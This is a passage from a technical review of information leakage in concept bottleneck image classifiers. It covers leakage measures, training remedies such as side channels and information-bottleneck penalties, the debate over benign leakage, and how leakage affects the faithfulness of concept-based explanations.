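In the first three rows, random concepts perform clearly worse than named ones, but in the last row random concepts beat LF-CBM by 15 points. The last two rows use the same images, so the difference between them probably comes from the network. If the network's output already separates the species well, a few random mixtures of that output are enough to tell them apart. Limiting the number of concepts does not reliably control leakage, and a developer needs a random baseline for each network.

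*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses random concepts as the worst case in a removal test on 102 similar-looking classes of plants. The test assumes that a model with less leakage should lose accuracy faster as concepts are removed from the bottleneck. But if a model kept all its leaked information in a single concept, its accuracy would also collapse once that concept was removed, so the test partly measures how widely a model spreads its information.

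### Responses to distant parts of the image

Locality tests check whether an encoder's value for a concept changes when the image is altered outside the region that determines that concept. Raman and colleagues drew pictures with up to eight objects, each independently a square or a triangle, so no object gave any information about another. Encoders with seven layers classified every object correctly, but the most disruptive change found elsewhere in the picture moved a concept's value by more than 0.9 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Shallower encoders were less sensitive, but the figure was at least 0.4 for every model tested. Raman and colleagues call this sensitivity "locality leakage", although it doesn't measure information about the label.

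Such worst-case changes rarely occur by chance. Covering part of a photograph is closer to ordinary use. The next table shows how much a concept's value changed on average when its own region was covered and when an unrelated concept's region was covered. COCO is a collection of everyday scenes, and ProbCBM is a model that represents concepts with random vectors.

| Images | Model | Own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
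|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | ordinary bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

A good encoder would have a high number in the first column and a low number in the second. In the bird data, the two numbers are nearly equal in every row. In one example, covering the tail did not change the model's prediction for "tail color", apparently because the model could infer the color from the rest of the bird.

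Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and ProbCBMs partly because of their low numbers in the second column. But their numbers in the first column are also lower, so these models respond less to covering any region, including the one they should depend on. The evidence is stronger for training on more varied combinations of concepts. A third test compared images that shared one concept but differed in others, and training on half of the available combinations reduced the largest differences to 0.06 for the drawn objects and 0.14 for the photographs.

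Covering parts of the image could also help find the source of a leak. If "fur" reveals the species, an experimenter could cover the animals' faces, fit a new predictor to the resulting concept values, and estimate the gap again. A much smaller gap would suggest that the extra information came from their faces.

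## Where the extra information comes from, and what removing it costs

An encoder can leak only if its output can hold extra information and training adds that information or fails to keep it out. Continuous values can hold extra information, and joint training, short lists of concepts and correlated concepts may lead the encoder to include it.

### Room for extra information

A yes-or-no value carries at most 1 bit, while a probability with enough decimal places could identify every image in a collection. Havasi and colleagues attribute the leakage in their cats-and-dogs example to this extra capacity. In that example, the head compares slightly different probabilities for "fur" and "tail".

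Marconato and colleagues instead attribute leakage to a failure to separate content from style. If cats and dogs differ only in something independent of fur and tail, such as ear shape, a concept aligned with fur can't reveal the species, no matter how many decimal places its value has.

Havasi and colleagues describe how much information the connection between encoder and head can carry, while Marconato and colleagues describe what the encoder sends through it. Failed separation is close to a restatement of leakage, since a value for "fur" that varies with the ears carries information about the ears. It doesn't explain how the encoder came to behave that way. Continuity is part of the explanation, but it isn't sufficient, as the reply shows, and it isn't necessary, because a hard concept can leak information through its errors.

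If an encoder gets 3% of the 112 bird attributes wrong, the pattern of errors could carry up to 22 bits per image, and identifying one of 200 species takes only 7.6. But training an encoder only to reproduce the annotations doesn't push it to encode the species in its errors, so this capacity alone is a weak predictor of how much a model will leak.

### What training rewards

Joint training can favor putting label information in the concept probabilities. Suppose the encoder would normally give both "fur" and "tail" a probability of 0.95. If it switches to 0.96 and 0.94 for cats, and the reverse for dogs, the log-likelihood of the annotations falls by only 0.0001 nats per image, because the increase for one concept almost cancels the decrease for the other. The log-likelihood of the label can rise by up to 0.693 nats if cats and dogs are equally common. For the switch to raise the total loss,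 the concept loss would need a weight λ of more than 6,000, whereas Havasi and colleagues used weights of 1 or less.

The table shows how lower weights changed their results, giving first the percentage of test cases in which a model got every concept right and then its label accuracy. The hospital data have 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", and the label is a score from 0 to 15 for how abnormal a patient's vital signs are.

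| Model | Hospital, all concepts right | Hospital, label | Birds, all concepts right | Birds, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

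With a λ of 0.01, the bird model got all 112 attributes right for only 0.1% of photographs, yet it named the species correctly for 82.1%. Getting every attribute right is a strict test, but the same kind of model did so for 47.7% of photographs when λ was 1.

Havasi and colleagues also attribute the soft models' generally lower concept accuracy to leakage, but the bird results are less convincing evidence for this. The independent soft encoder and the hard encoder both learn from the annotations alone, so leakage can't explain why the soft encoder scored 48.1% and the hard encoder 68.0%. The gap is more likely due to training length, since the soft models trained for 60 passes through the data and the hard model for 150. On the hospital data, where both trained for 20 passes, they scored the same.

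Joint training also doesn't fully explain leakage, since sequentially trained encoders leaked in the digit test. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) found that encoders keep even information that is useless for the label. They used Shapes3D, the drawn objects in colored rooms from earlier comparisons, with the object's shape as the label. They left orientation off the list of concepts and treated it as irrelevant to the label. An ordinary bottleneck model's learned values supplied 20.6% of the information needed to identify the orientation, beyond what the annotated concepts revealed.

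Almudévar and colleagues attribute leakage to the usual training loss, which requires each value to predict its concept but never penalizes it for containing anything else. Even a value that encoded the entire image would satisfy this loss. This explains why leakage occurs even when training doesn't reward it. Joint training explains why the leaked information so often includes information about the label.

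### Missing concepts and correlated ones

The extra information is useful when the list of concepts is too short for the task. A model that has to recognize reptiles without a concept for "scales" can be accurate only if something else in the bottleneck indicates scales. But a complete list doesn't prevent leakage. Havasi and colleagues regard both of their lists as complete, yet the joint models with a low λ still distorted their concepts.

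Hard models can also make unreliable predictions when concepts are correlated. Suppose an encoder can't distinguish whether an animal has fur or scales and gives each a probability of 0.5. An ordinary hard model draws the two values independently, so a quarter of its draws have both and another quarter have neither. Its head learned from annotations in which no animal had both, so its predictions for those draws are unreliable. A soft model passes the two probabilities to its head, which can learn that this pattern means "one or the other".

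This explains why hard models lose accuracy that soft ones keep. It explains leakage itself less well, because it concerns how well a model can express its uncertainty about the listed concepts, and the fur-and-scales example requires no information from outside the list.

### Hard concepts and the autoregressive predictor

Havasi and colleagues kept hard concepts to protect against leakage and tried to recover the lost accuracy in other ways. For correlated concepts, they used an autoregressive predictor, which predicts them in sequence.

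1. Predict the first concept from the image and draw a 1 or a 0.
2. Predict the second concept from the image and the first draw.
3. Continue down the list, using all the earlier draws each time.
4. Give the complete list to the head, repeat the process 200 times, and average the head's predictions.

If the first draw is "fur", the probability of "scales" can now fall to zero, so impossible combinations disappear. On the bird data, this raised label accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7%, within a point of the best soft model. On the hospital data, it gave the best results for both concepts and labels.

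A correction must also affect concepts that come earlier in the sequence. If someone sets "scales" to 1, the model fixes that value in every draw and weights each draw by the probability it had given to "scales" before the correction. Draws with fur get a weight of zero, so correcting the second concept also determines the first. The method is slower, with each pass through the hospital data taking 173 seconds instead of 27 and each pass through the bird data taking 83 instead of 51.

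Hard concepts mostly keep information from the label head instead of removing it. Almudévar and colleagues examined the real-valued scores from which an autoregressive model draws its 1s and 0s. Those scores revealed about as much about unlisted attributes as an ordinary bottleneck model's did, 18.4% against 18.1% on Shapes3D. The label head couldn't use much of this information, and label accuracy was 29.7%, compared with 100% for the ordinary model. Someone who reads the scores as an explanation therefore still sees contaminated values, even though the head receives cleaner ones.

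### A side channel for the rest

When the concept list is incomplete, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of unnamed yes-or-no values. They used 20 for the hospital data and 100 for the birds. During training, the head receives the annotated concepts and the model's own side-channel values, and minimizing the label loss trains the side channel to supply the information about the label that the concepts lack.

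During training, the head receives annotations instead of the learned concepts, so distorting "fur" can't improve its predictions. This may be why the design worked, while an unnamed dimension barely helped the jointly trained model of Mahinpei and colleagues.

With the side channel on, the hard models matched the label accuracy of soft joint models that had the same short lists. A developer can also switch it off. A small extra network then estimates which side-channel values usually accompany the given concepts, and the model averages over those instead of using the values for the actual image. Comparing the two modes gives an estimate of how complete the list is:

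completeness = I(label; concepts) / I(label; concepts and image)

If the concepts provide 3 bits of information about the label and the image raises the total to 4, completeness is 0.75. A score of 1 means that the image adds nothing, but more concepts can still help a person correct the model. For example, the color of a bird's belly may determine the species but be hidden in the photograph. Including that color as a concept doesn't raise completeness, but it improves the prediction when someone supplies it.

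The side channel moves information from the named concepts into unnamed values without removing it from the model. This makes the named concepts easier to trust, but the unnamed values may be impossible to interpret. Corrections remained effective on average, although on the bird data they helped less when the model had only one or two groups of concepts.

### A penalty on everything but the concept

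Almudévar and colleagues try to remove the extra information from the learned values themselves with an information bottleneck. For each concept, they add a training penalty on I(M;X∣C), the information that the learned value M carries about the image X once the annotated value C is known.

1. The encoder computes a score for the concept and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.
2. Every image has a target score, 3 if the annotation says the concept is present and −3 if it says the concept is absent.
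3. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noisy score and an equally noisy target, which comes to half the squared distance between the two.
4. Training minimizes the label loss, the concept loss and γ times this penalty.

If the encoder gives "fur" a score of 3.5 for cats and 2.5 for dogs, the penalty is 0.125 nats per image. The average penalty is an upper limit on the extra information. Because of the noise, a head that sees only this score could identify the species just 69% of the time. A larger γ pushes both scores toward 3.

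The next table shows the effect. "Revealed" is the share of the information about unlisted attributes that the learned values supply beyond the annotated concepts. On Shapes3D, these attributes are the floor and wall colors.

| Model | Shapes3D, revealed | Shapes3D, label accuracy | Birds, revealed | Birds, label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
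| Autoregressive | 18.4% | 29.7% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Penalty, low γ | 2.5% | 100% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Penalty, medium γ | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Penalty, high γ | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On the drawn rooms, the strongest penalty removes the extra information, and label accuracy falls to about what the listed concepts support. The low-γ result, 2.5% revealed with perfect accuracy, is misleadingly good because the measure covers only the floor and wall colors and misses information about the object's shape. The listed concepts predict shape poorly, so a model that still identifies it every time must be getting it from the learned values.

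The evidence from photographs is weaker. On the birds, the drop from 3.8% to 2.4% is not much larger than the reported spread of about one percentage point for each figure. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs, the strongest penalty lowered the share only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while label accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. Concept accuracy hardly changed on either dataset. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult with such varied images. For tasks that need the lost information, they suggest adding an unnamed value to hold it, which would again be a side channel.

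### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because complete lists of concepts are rare. Annotation is expensive, and no one can foresee every concept that a future task will need. Foundation models can propose longer lists, but models built on those lists tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that the lists are still incomplete. Foundation models may also be unable to recognize highly specialized concepts. If the list is incomplete, a model that uses only the listed concepts must be inaccurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* cites user studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability.

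The paper also questions the evidence that leakage is harmful. Several models that leak by design, including concept embedding models, respond to corrections at least as well as independently trained ones. People who claim that leakage makes a model "uninterpretable" usually don't define interpretability in a way that an experiment could test. If the list of concepts is incomplete, even a leak-free model can't fully explain the label, so either kind of model offers a partial explanation at best. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can cause failures on unfamiliar data and doesn't try to rebut the safety concerns, but regards misleading shortcuts as a problem with neural networks in general.

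On this view, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. Correcting a concept overwrites one part of its representation and leaves a residual part, R, unchanged.

- Sufficiency means that the residual parts contain everything the image reveals about the label beyond the listed concepts, so I(Y;R∣C) ≈ I(Y;X∣C).
- Localization means that a concept's own contribution to the label is in the part that a correction overwrites.

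To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss, which is the label loss after every listed concept is set to its correct value. With an ideal head, the minimum of this loss is H(Y∣C) − I(Y;R∣C). The data fix the first term, so training can lower this minimum only by putting more of the missing information into R. Localization has no such guarantee, but the paper conjectures that it follows because networks prefer simple solutions, and using the corrected value directly is simpler than storing the same concept elsewhere.

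The main experiment tested two models on the bird photographs, using 22 of the 112 attributes. One was a hybrid trained with the intervention loss, with 500 unnamed values beside the 22 named ones. The other was an independently trained model without unnamed values.

| | Hybrid | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| AUC for the concepts | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The hybrid also used the concepts similarly to the independent model. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models' heads, and on average 4.3 of the five were for the same concepts. Two independent models with different random starting points shared 4.5, while a hybrid without the intervention loss shared only 2.0 with the independent model. Both heads therefore favor the same concepts, although 500 smaller weights could together contribute more to a prediction than the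 top five.

### Does the information have to be inside the concepts?

In their strongest reply, researchers who treat leakage as a defect accept that incomplete lists are common but ask where the missing information should go. Espinosa Zarlenga counts anything that reaches the head from outside the listed concepts as leakage, including the hybrid's 500 unnamed values, but Havasi and colleagues propose much the same arrangement as a way to avoid leakage. The gap of almost 26 points between the two bird models therefore shows that the head needs information from outside the list, but not that "wing color" should carry any of it.

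Some of the disagreement is thus about terminology, but it is substantive for concept embedding models, where the extra information is inside the representation of a named concept. Havasi and colleagues' objection fully applies to these models, since a person can't know whether a value is high because the concept is present or because the value encodes something else. Almudévar and colleagues add that if removing this information lowers accuracy, the drop shows how much the predictions had depended on unlisted attributes, so it isn't a flaw of the remedy.

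Keeping the extra information separate still leaves a problem. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) found that correct information from a person could make hybrids worse.

The proof uses the label C + 3U, where 3 stands in for any number above 1. C is a listed concept, U is an unlisted one, and both are fair bits. The unnamed value is 1 if the learned concept and U differ, so the head can recover U by comparing the unnamed value with the learned concept. Suppose C is 1 and U is 0, so the true label is 1, but the encoder wrongly sets the learned concept to 0.

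| | Concept | Unnamed value | Head's estimate of U | Predicted label | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Correcting the concept makes the head misread the unnamed value. If the encoder is wrong in 1% of cases, localization holds exactly and sufficiency falls short by only 0.056 nats out of a possible 0.693. But correcting the concept raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 0.09.

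Verghese and colleagues call the possible harm arbitrarily large because replacing the 3 with ever bigger numbers increases it without limit. But bigger numbers also spread out the labels, and relative to the labels' variance, the harm always stays below four times the encoder's error rate. The theorem also establishes less than it seems to, because Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that the two conditions can't guarantee useful corrections without a suitable head. A head trained with the intervention loss would have been penalized for the mistake in the table.

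Verghese and colleagues trained hybrids on 80 different lists of 50 bird attributes and corrected the attributes one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the intervention loss, correcting all 50 attributes lowered the average label loss by 0.0019, as intended, whereas without it the label loss rose by 0.0198. But in 91.2% of the orders, the label loss rose above its starting value at some point along the way. People rarely check 50 attributes, so they would often stop partway.

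The likely reason is that a correction changes one value without updating the unnamed ones, which creates combinations that did not occur in the head's training. The remedy is a monotonic loss. Training corrects a random set of concepts, then one more, and penalizes the model only if that last correction raises the label loss. This penalty adjusts the head and the unnamed values but not the learned concepts.

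| Training | Orders with harm along the way | Average worst harm | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention loss | 91.2% | 0.0054 | 78.2% |
| Intervention and monotonic loss | 51.4% | 0.0004 | 78.1% |

The harm was frequent but small. Even without the monotonic loss, its worst value averaged about a quarter of the 0.0198 that the intervention loss had eliminated. Two other results are harder to reconcile with the defense of leakage. Harm was greater with less complete concept lists, which is where leakage is necessary according to the defense. The intervention loss also raised the squared error of the concept predictions from 0.141 to 0.156, and the monotonic loss lowered it only to 0.146.

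### Evidence that would decide the dispute

No published comparison yet separates the need for extra information from the need to store it in named concepts. An experiment could do so by giving two models the same incomplete concept list, with one model leaking through its named concepts and the other having clean named concepts and a side channel. It would need CTL or a similar score to confirm that the named concepts differ in leakage, because concept accuracy and AUC can't. If the clean model matched the other's label accuracy and responded at least as well to corrections, there would be little reason to tolerate leakage in a named concept. If it consistently did worse, that would show that leakage inside concepts is useful. The side-channel results of Havasi and colleagues suggest that the clean model would do as well, but they report average accuracy after corrections, which can hide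 harm to individual cases or under particular correction orders.

The test should use corrections from people who choose what to check. Correcting concepts in random order creates combinations that no expert would produce, such as a corrected wing color beside an uncorrected value for a closely related attribute, so it may exaggerate the harm. But experts might focus on doubtful images, where the harm could be greater than average. The test should also include noisy images, because concept embedding models kept corrupted information in those images even after every correction.

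The comparison should also include a model with a longer list of concepts. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for signs in a foundation model's representations that an unlisted concept is making the relationships between listed ones inconsistent, then add that concept to the interpretable model. Where this recovers most of the lost accuracy, neither leakage nor a large side channel is necessary. A real test of the defense would use specialized tasks for which nobody can name the missing concept.

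## Leakage and the faithfulness of concept-based explanations

Leaked information may make a model more accurate, but it also changes what people can learn from the model's explanations. An explanation is unfaithful if it doesn't report what the prediction depends on. Even if it reports this correctly, it can mislead readers by using words that don't mean what they think. Leakage causes the second problem, and a model can have either problem without the other.

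### Why a leaky explanation can be faithful

The explanation from a bottleneck model with a linear head is a list of weights and learned concept values. The head computes the label score from exactly these numbers, so the list is faithful by construction. If "claws" has a weight of 4, lowering its value by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.4, whatever information the value carries.

This holds only if the user sees everything the head receives. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes the representation passed to the head from the concept score shown to the user. In the simplest models they are the same number. In a concept embedding model, the head receives a vector for each concept while the user sees a single probability, so two photographs can have identical probabilities for every concept and still get different labels. A bypass from the image straight to the head has the same effect. A display that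 shows "young: yes" when the head received 0.98 also hides decimals that may have determined the label.

The list also leaves out how the encoder, where leakage happens, computed the concept values. It shows only how those values led to the label.

### A correct weight and a misled reader

The "young" example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* shows how a faithful explanation can mislead. A model labels photographs of celebrities as male or female, and its value for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team in the picture. The paper uses the example as an illustration and doesn't report it as a measured result, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the score for "male" minus the score for "female" is

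10 × young + 3 × beard − 8

and the photograph shows a clean-shaven young man.

| Photograph | Value of "young" | Score | Probability of "male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team name visible | 0.98 | 1.8 | 86% |
| Team name painted over | 0.70 | −1.0 | 27% |

Both values count as "young", so concept accuracy is the same for both pictures. For the first picture, the explanation correctly attributes 9.8 points to "young" and none to "beard". Replacing 0.98 with 0.70 inside the model, without changing the picture, also gives a probability of 27%.

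A reader of this explanation will probably conclude that the model treats youth as a sign of being male. They would then wrongly expect the same label for the second picture, where the man is just as young. Without the team name, 7.0 of the 9.8 points would remain. The other 2.8 reverse the prediction, but the list shows only the total.

In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a learned concept for "red" also activates on a few blue objects, and the model labels one of them positive because "red" is active. The explanation is that the object is red, but anyone looking at it can see that it is blue. This mistake is easier to catch than the one in the "young" example, where the man really is young, so looking at the picture doesn't help.

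### Alignment and faithfulness as separate properties

Post-hoc explainers translate a trained network's internal values into concepts. For these explainers, Marconato and colleagues call alignment and faithfulness orthogonal, meaning that an explanation can have either one without the other. Alignment concerns how the explanation's concepts relate to the reader's concepts, while faithfulness concerns how they relate to the network's internal values.

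Suppose an explainer adds a detector for "young" to a finished network. If the detector matches human judgments of age perfectly but the network does not use age, the explanation is aligned but unfaithful. If the detector instead copies an internal value that the network relies on heavily but that mixes age with team names, the explanation is faithful but misaligned.

In a strict bottleneck model, the concepts in the explanation are the values the network itself uses to predict the label, so there is no translation step that could introduce errors. Marconato and colleagues consider this a major attraction of built-in concepts. But it guarantees only faithfulness. The values can still mix age with team names, so faithfulness doesn't imply alignment in either kind of model. A built-in explanation can be unfaithful only if the model departs from the strict design, for example through a bypass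 or a hidden vector.

The two properties are still connected in practice. Marconato and colleagues suggest that a post-hoc explainer should use an invertible translation, which loses no information. Learning one for ℓ yes-or-no concepts may take up to 2^ℓ annotated examples if the network's values are misaligned, but only a number proportional to ℓ if they are aligned. For ten concepts, that is up to 1,024 examples versus roughly ten. Misalignment, including leakage, thus makes a network harder to explain faithfully. Even with an invertible translation, the explainer still has to identify which of the translated concepts the network uses.

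### Four combinations

Four versions of the celebrity model show the possible combinations. Each displays a value for "young" and a weight. In the faithful versions, the head computes the label from that value. In the unfaithful versions, a separate predictor determines the label directly from the team name in the image, so the displayed weight has no effect. The table shows the effect of painting over the team name in the image and the effect of overwriting the value of "young" inside the model.

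| Version | Value of "young" after painting | Label score after painting | Label score after overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and faithful | same | same | changes as the weight implies |
| Leaky and faithful | changes | changes | changes as the weight implies |
| Clean and unfaithful | same | changes | same |
| Leaky and unfaithful | changes | changes | same |

Painting over the team name tests for leakage, and overwriting the value of "young" tests for faithfulness. Painting over the name alone can't distinguish the two leaky versions, because the value and the score change together in both. The team name therefore seems to affect the label through "young" in both versions, but overwriting the value shows that it doesn't in the unfaithful one.

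The clean and faithful version explains a bad model well. The reader learns that the model uses age to predict gender and can reject it for that reason. With the leaky and faithful version, the reader gets the right number but misunderstands what it measures. The clean and unfaithful version makes a true statement about the man's age, but that statement has nothing to do with the label, and changing it would never affect the prediction. The leaky and unfaithful version has both problems.

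Many real models fall between these cases. The head of a hybrid model uses both the named concepts and some unnamed values, so a list of the named concepts is an accurate but incomplete explanation of the prediction.

### Should a misleading explanation count as faithful?

Some researchers use "faithful" in a broader sense that also requires the absence of leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* includes two leakage scores among its faithfulness metrics. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues write in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* that concept leakage undermines faithfulness.

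There is a good argument for this usage. People turn an explanation such as "young, weight 10, value 0.98" into a sentence such as "the model chose 'male' because the man is young". As a claim about the whole model, that sentence is wrong, because the model would have chosen "female" for the same young man without the team name. If the sentence is the explanation, it is unfaithful in the usual sense, because it is wrong about what the prediction depends on.

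Faithfulness therefore depends on what counts as the explanation and which part of the model it describes. The numbers are faithful to the label head, but the sentence is unfaithful to the path from the image to the label. Either sense is reasonable if the researcher says which one they mean.

The narrow sense is more useful for deciding what to repair. A leaky concept needs a better encoder or a name that covers everything it encodes. Fixing an unfaithful explanation means removing the bypass or showing the user what the head receives. In the clean and unfaithful version, even a perfect concept for "young" would not change any prediction.

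The broader sense is a useful warning about marketing built-in explanations as "faithful by design". The phrase is true of the concept values used to make the prediction, but readers will easily assume it also covers the concept names.

### A low leakage score in an unfaithful model

If a model doesn't use its concepts to predict the label, those concepts can be free of leakage and still explain nothing. One of the models in *Measuring What Matters* comes close to this.

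The paper's test images show fictional robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. A rule known to the researchers gives the probability of each type from the robot's body parts. The rule uses foot shape, among other features. Feet are either pointy or flat and come in ten subtypes, but the training images include only six. The 12 concepts include one for each of these six, but none for "pointy feet". In the test set, 40% of the robots have one of the other four subtypes. All the foot concepts are false for these robots, so even correct concept values don't reveal whether their feet are pointy.

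The energy-based model in this comparison encodes the image once and uses that encoding to detect the concepts, to predict the label from the concepts, and to predict the label directly. Until someone corrects a concept, the model outputs the directly predicted label, which does not depend on the concept values it displays.

This model had the lowest leakage in the comparison. It scored 0.0017 on CTL, Parisini and colleagues' measure of how much more a learned concept reveals about the label than its annotated version does. The ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.0523. *Measuring What Matters* attributes the low score to the direct route. Presumably, training puts less label information into the concepts when the model can predict the label without them.

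These scores come from a single training run per model, and the paper doesn't test its explanation for the difference. The energy-based model was also the least consistent of the four tested with this list. Its accuracy over ten runs averaged 74.0% with a standard error of 3.2 points, so single runs typically differed from the average by about ten points. Another run might have given a different leakage score. Poor concept detection, which lowers CTL, could also have contributed to the difference.

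However, the model's design alone makes its concept values an unfaithful explanation, whatever their exact leakage score. CTL is computed from those values, so it can't detect a route that bypasses them. In another experiment, removing the concept terms from the training loss raised the model's accuracy by about 8 points on average over four runs, which confirms that the direct route doesn't need the concepts.

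The energy-based model also shows a weakness in using corrections to test faithfulness. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that corrections can distinguish a model that bases its label on its concepts from one that merely outputs them alongside the label. The energy-based model switches to the concept route only after a correction. Its accuracy rose from 74.0% to 84.3% with every concept corrected, so it seems to pass the test, but this improvement is no evidence that its explanations are faithful without corrections.

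### Giving a model its own answers

*Measuring What Matters* includes a more revealing intervention test, which replaces a model's concept probabilities with the model's own yes-or-no answers. If the model gives "has knees" a probability of 0.8, the test replaces it with "yes". The answers don't change, so the model's accuracy should stay the same if its label depends only on them.

The table shows results for the list of 12 concepts. The changes are in percentage points, averaged over three limits on the number of corrections, and cover only the robots that the researchers' procedure selected for correction.

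| Model | CTL (one run) | Change with its own answers | Change with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

The ordinary bottleneck leaked about 30 times as much as the energy-based model, as measured by CTL. But it lost no accuracy when it received its own rounded answers, so its accuracy didn't depend on information in the decimals. The energy-based model lost 6 points because the intervention switched it from the direct route to the concept route.

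In another experiment, the training labels for the same 12 concepts came from CLIP instead of the program that generated the robots. Using each model's own answers now lowered accuracy by 11.3 points for the bottleneck model and 44.5 points for the energy-based model. Using the correct answers lowered it by 14.7 and 43.2 points, respectively. Because accuracy fell by similar amounts whether or not the answers were correct, the paper concludes that models trained on automated concepts rely on leakage.

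This is plausible, but the intervention could also reduce accuracy without leakage. The bottleneck in this experiment uses scores instead of probabilities, and an intervention sets a score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values, so the head receives more extreme values than usual. The same uncertainty applies to a test on 25 bird species, where correcting every concept in a CLIP-based model reduced its accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5% in a single run. The paper doesn't report an own-answer test for the birds.

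### Available information and used information

Most leakage measures, including Λ and LEAK, estimate what a new predictor could learn from the concept values. They don't measure whether or how the model's own head uses that information.

If the head in the celebrity model gave "young" a weight of zero, the concept's value would still reveal the team name and the leakage scores would be the same, but the predicted label wouldn't depend on it. The explanation would correctly list a contribution of zero, so the leak couldn't mislead anyone about the prediction. Marconato and colleagues similarly argue that concepts that never appear in an explanation don't have to be aligned. The leak would still be a problem for a developer who reused the concept in another model.

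In the robot example, the researchers tried to predict whether a robot with an unfamiliar foot subtype had pointy or flat feet, using the vectors that a concept embedding model passes to its head for the six foot concepts. They fitted one probe on robots with unfamiliar feet and tested it on other such robots. They fitted a second probe on the training robots, whose feet were all familiar. They also measured how much the head's own score for "Glorp" differed between pointy and flat feet.

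| Run | Accuracy of probe fitted on unfamiliar feet | Accuracy of probe fitted on familiar feet | Score difference, familiar feet | Score difference, unfamiliar feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 89.9% | 11.3 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 99.4% | 57.6% | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 100.0% | 29.6% | 8.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 100.0% | 47.5% | 13.3 | 0.9 |

The first probe recovered the foot shape almost perfectly in every run. For unfamiliar feet, the head still responded strongly to the shape in the first run but hardly used it in the third. A difference of 0.1 changes the odds of "Glorp" by about 10%, whereas a difference of 8.4 changes them by a factor of more than 4,000.

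The second probe suggests that this is because the vectors encode unfamiliar feet differently from familiar ones, so a predictor trained only on familiar feet often can't decode them. In the third run, this probe did worse than chance. The head was also trained only on familiar feet, and the model's accuracy on robots with unfamiliar feet fits this explanation, at 83% in the first run and between 71% and 74% in the others.

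A leakage test that fitted a new predictor to unfamiliar robots would give nearly the same result for all four runs. However, an explanation that omitted foot shape would leave out a major influence on the label in the first run but only a very small one in the third.

### Contributions from irrelevant concepts

Another approach is to examine what contributes to a model's decisions. In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) point out that a transparent model can still base its decisions on irrelevant information, which they define as information leakage. They describe their metric, Irrelevant Concept Contribution (ICC), as the first to directly quantify leakage in bottleneck models, although preprints describing CTL and LEAK had appeared in spring 2025.

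The celebrity model shows how such a measure differs from a test of available information, though this calculation only illustrates the idea and is not the formula for ICC. For a bearded young man with the team name visible, "young" contributes 9.8 points and "beard" contributes 3. If age is irrelevant to the label, 77% of the total contribution comes from an irrelevant concept. If the weight for "young" were zero, that share would also be zero, even though the value of "young" would leak as much information about the label as before.

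Schoen and colleagues used ICC to compare different bottleneck designs, training methods and ways of reaching a decision. They report that models can achieve state-of-the-art accuracy on common image datasets using only relevant concepts that contribute positively to the decision. This result appears to conflict with the view that accurate models usually need information from outside the concept list.

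But a relevant concept can also leak. If the encoder stored the team name in "beard" instead of "young", the simple calculation would find no irrelevant contribution, because beards are relevant to the label. Any measure that classifies concepts as relevant or irrelevant by name alone has this limitation. It can show that a model relies on a concept it shouldn't need, but finding out what the relevant concepts contain still requires a test of available information.

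### Why completeness can rise through leakage

Marconato and colleagues list the completeness score, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2020, as one way to assess the faithfulness of post-hoc concepts. The score measures how much information the concepts contain about the label. Concepts that contain very little can't account for the network's predictions.

Leaked information can raise such a score because it is also information about the label. Suppose again that the true concepts carry 3 of the image's 4 bits about the label, for a completeness of 0.75. If an encoder stores the missing bit in the decimals of its value for "fur", the learned concepts carry all 4 bits, and a score based on them is 1, even though the list of concepts is the same.

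For an encoder without randomness, the information in the image splits into two parts:

I(X;Y) = I(M;Y) + I(X;Y∣M)

The last term is the information about the label that the learned concepts do not cover. The total is fixed, so each additional bit that leaks into M reduces this term by one bit. Leakage therefore has the same effect on the score as better coverage.

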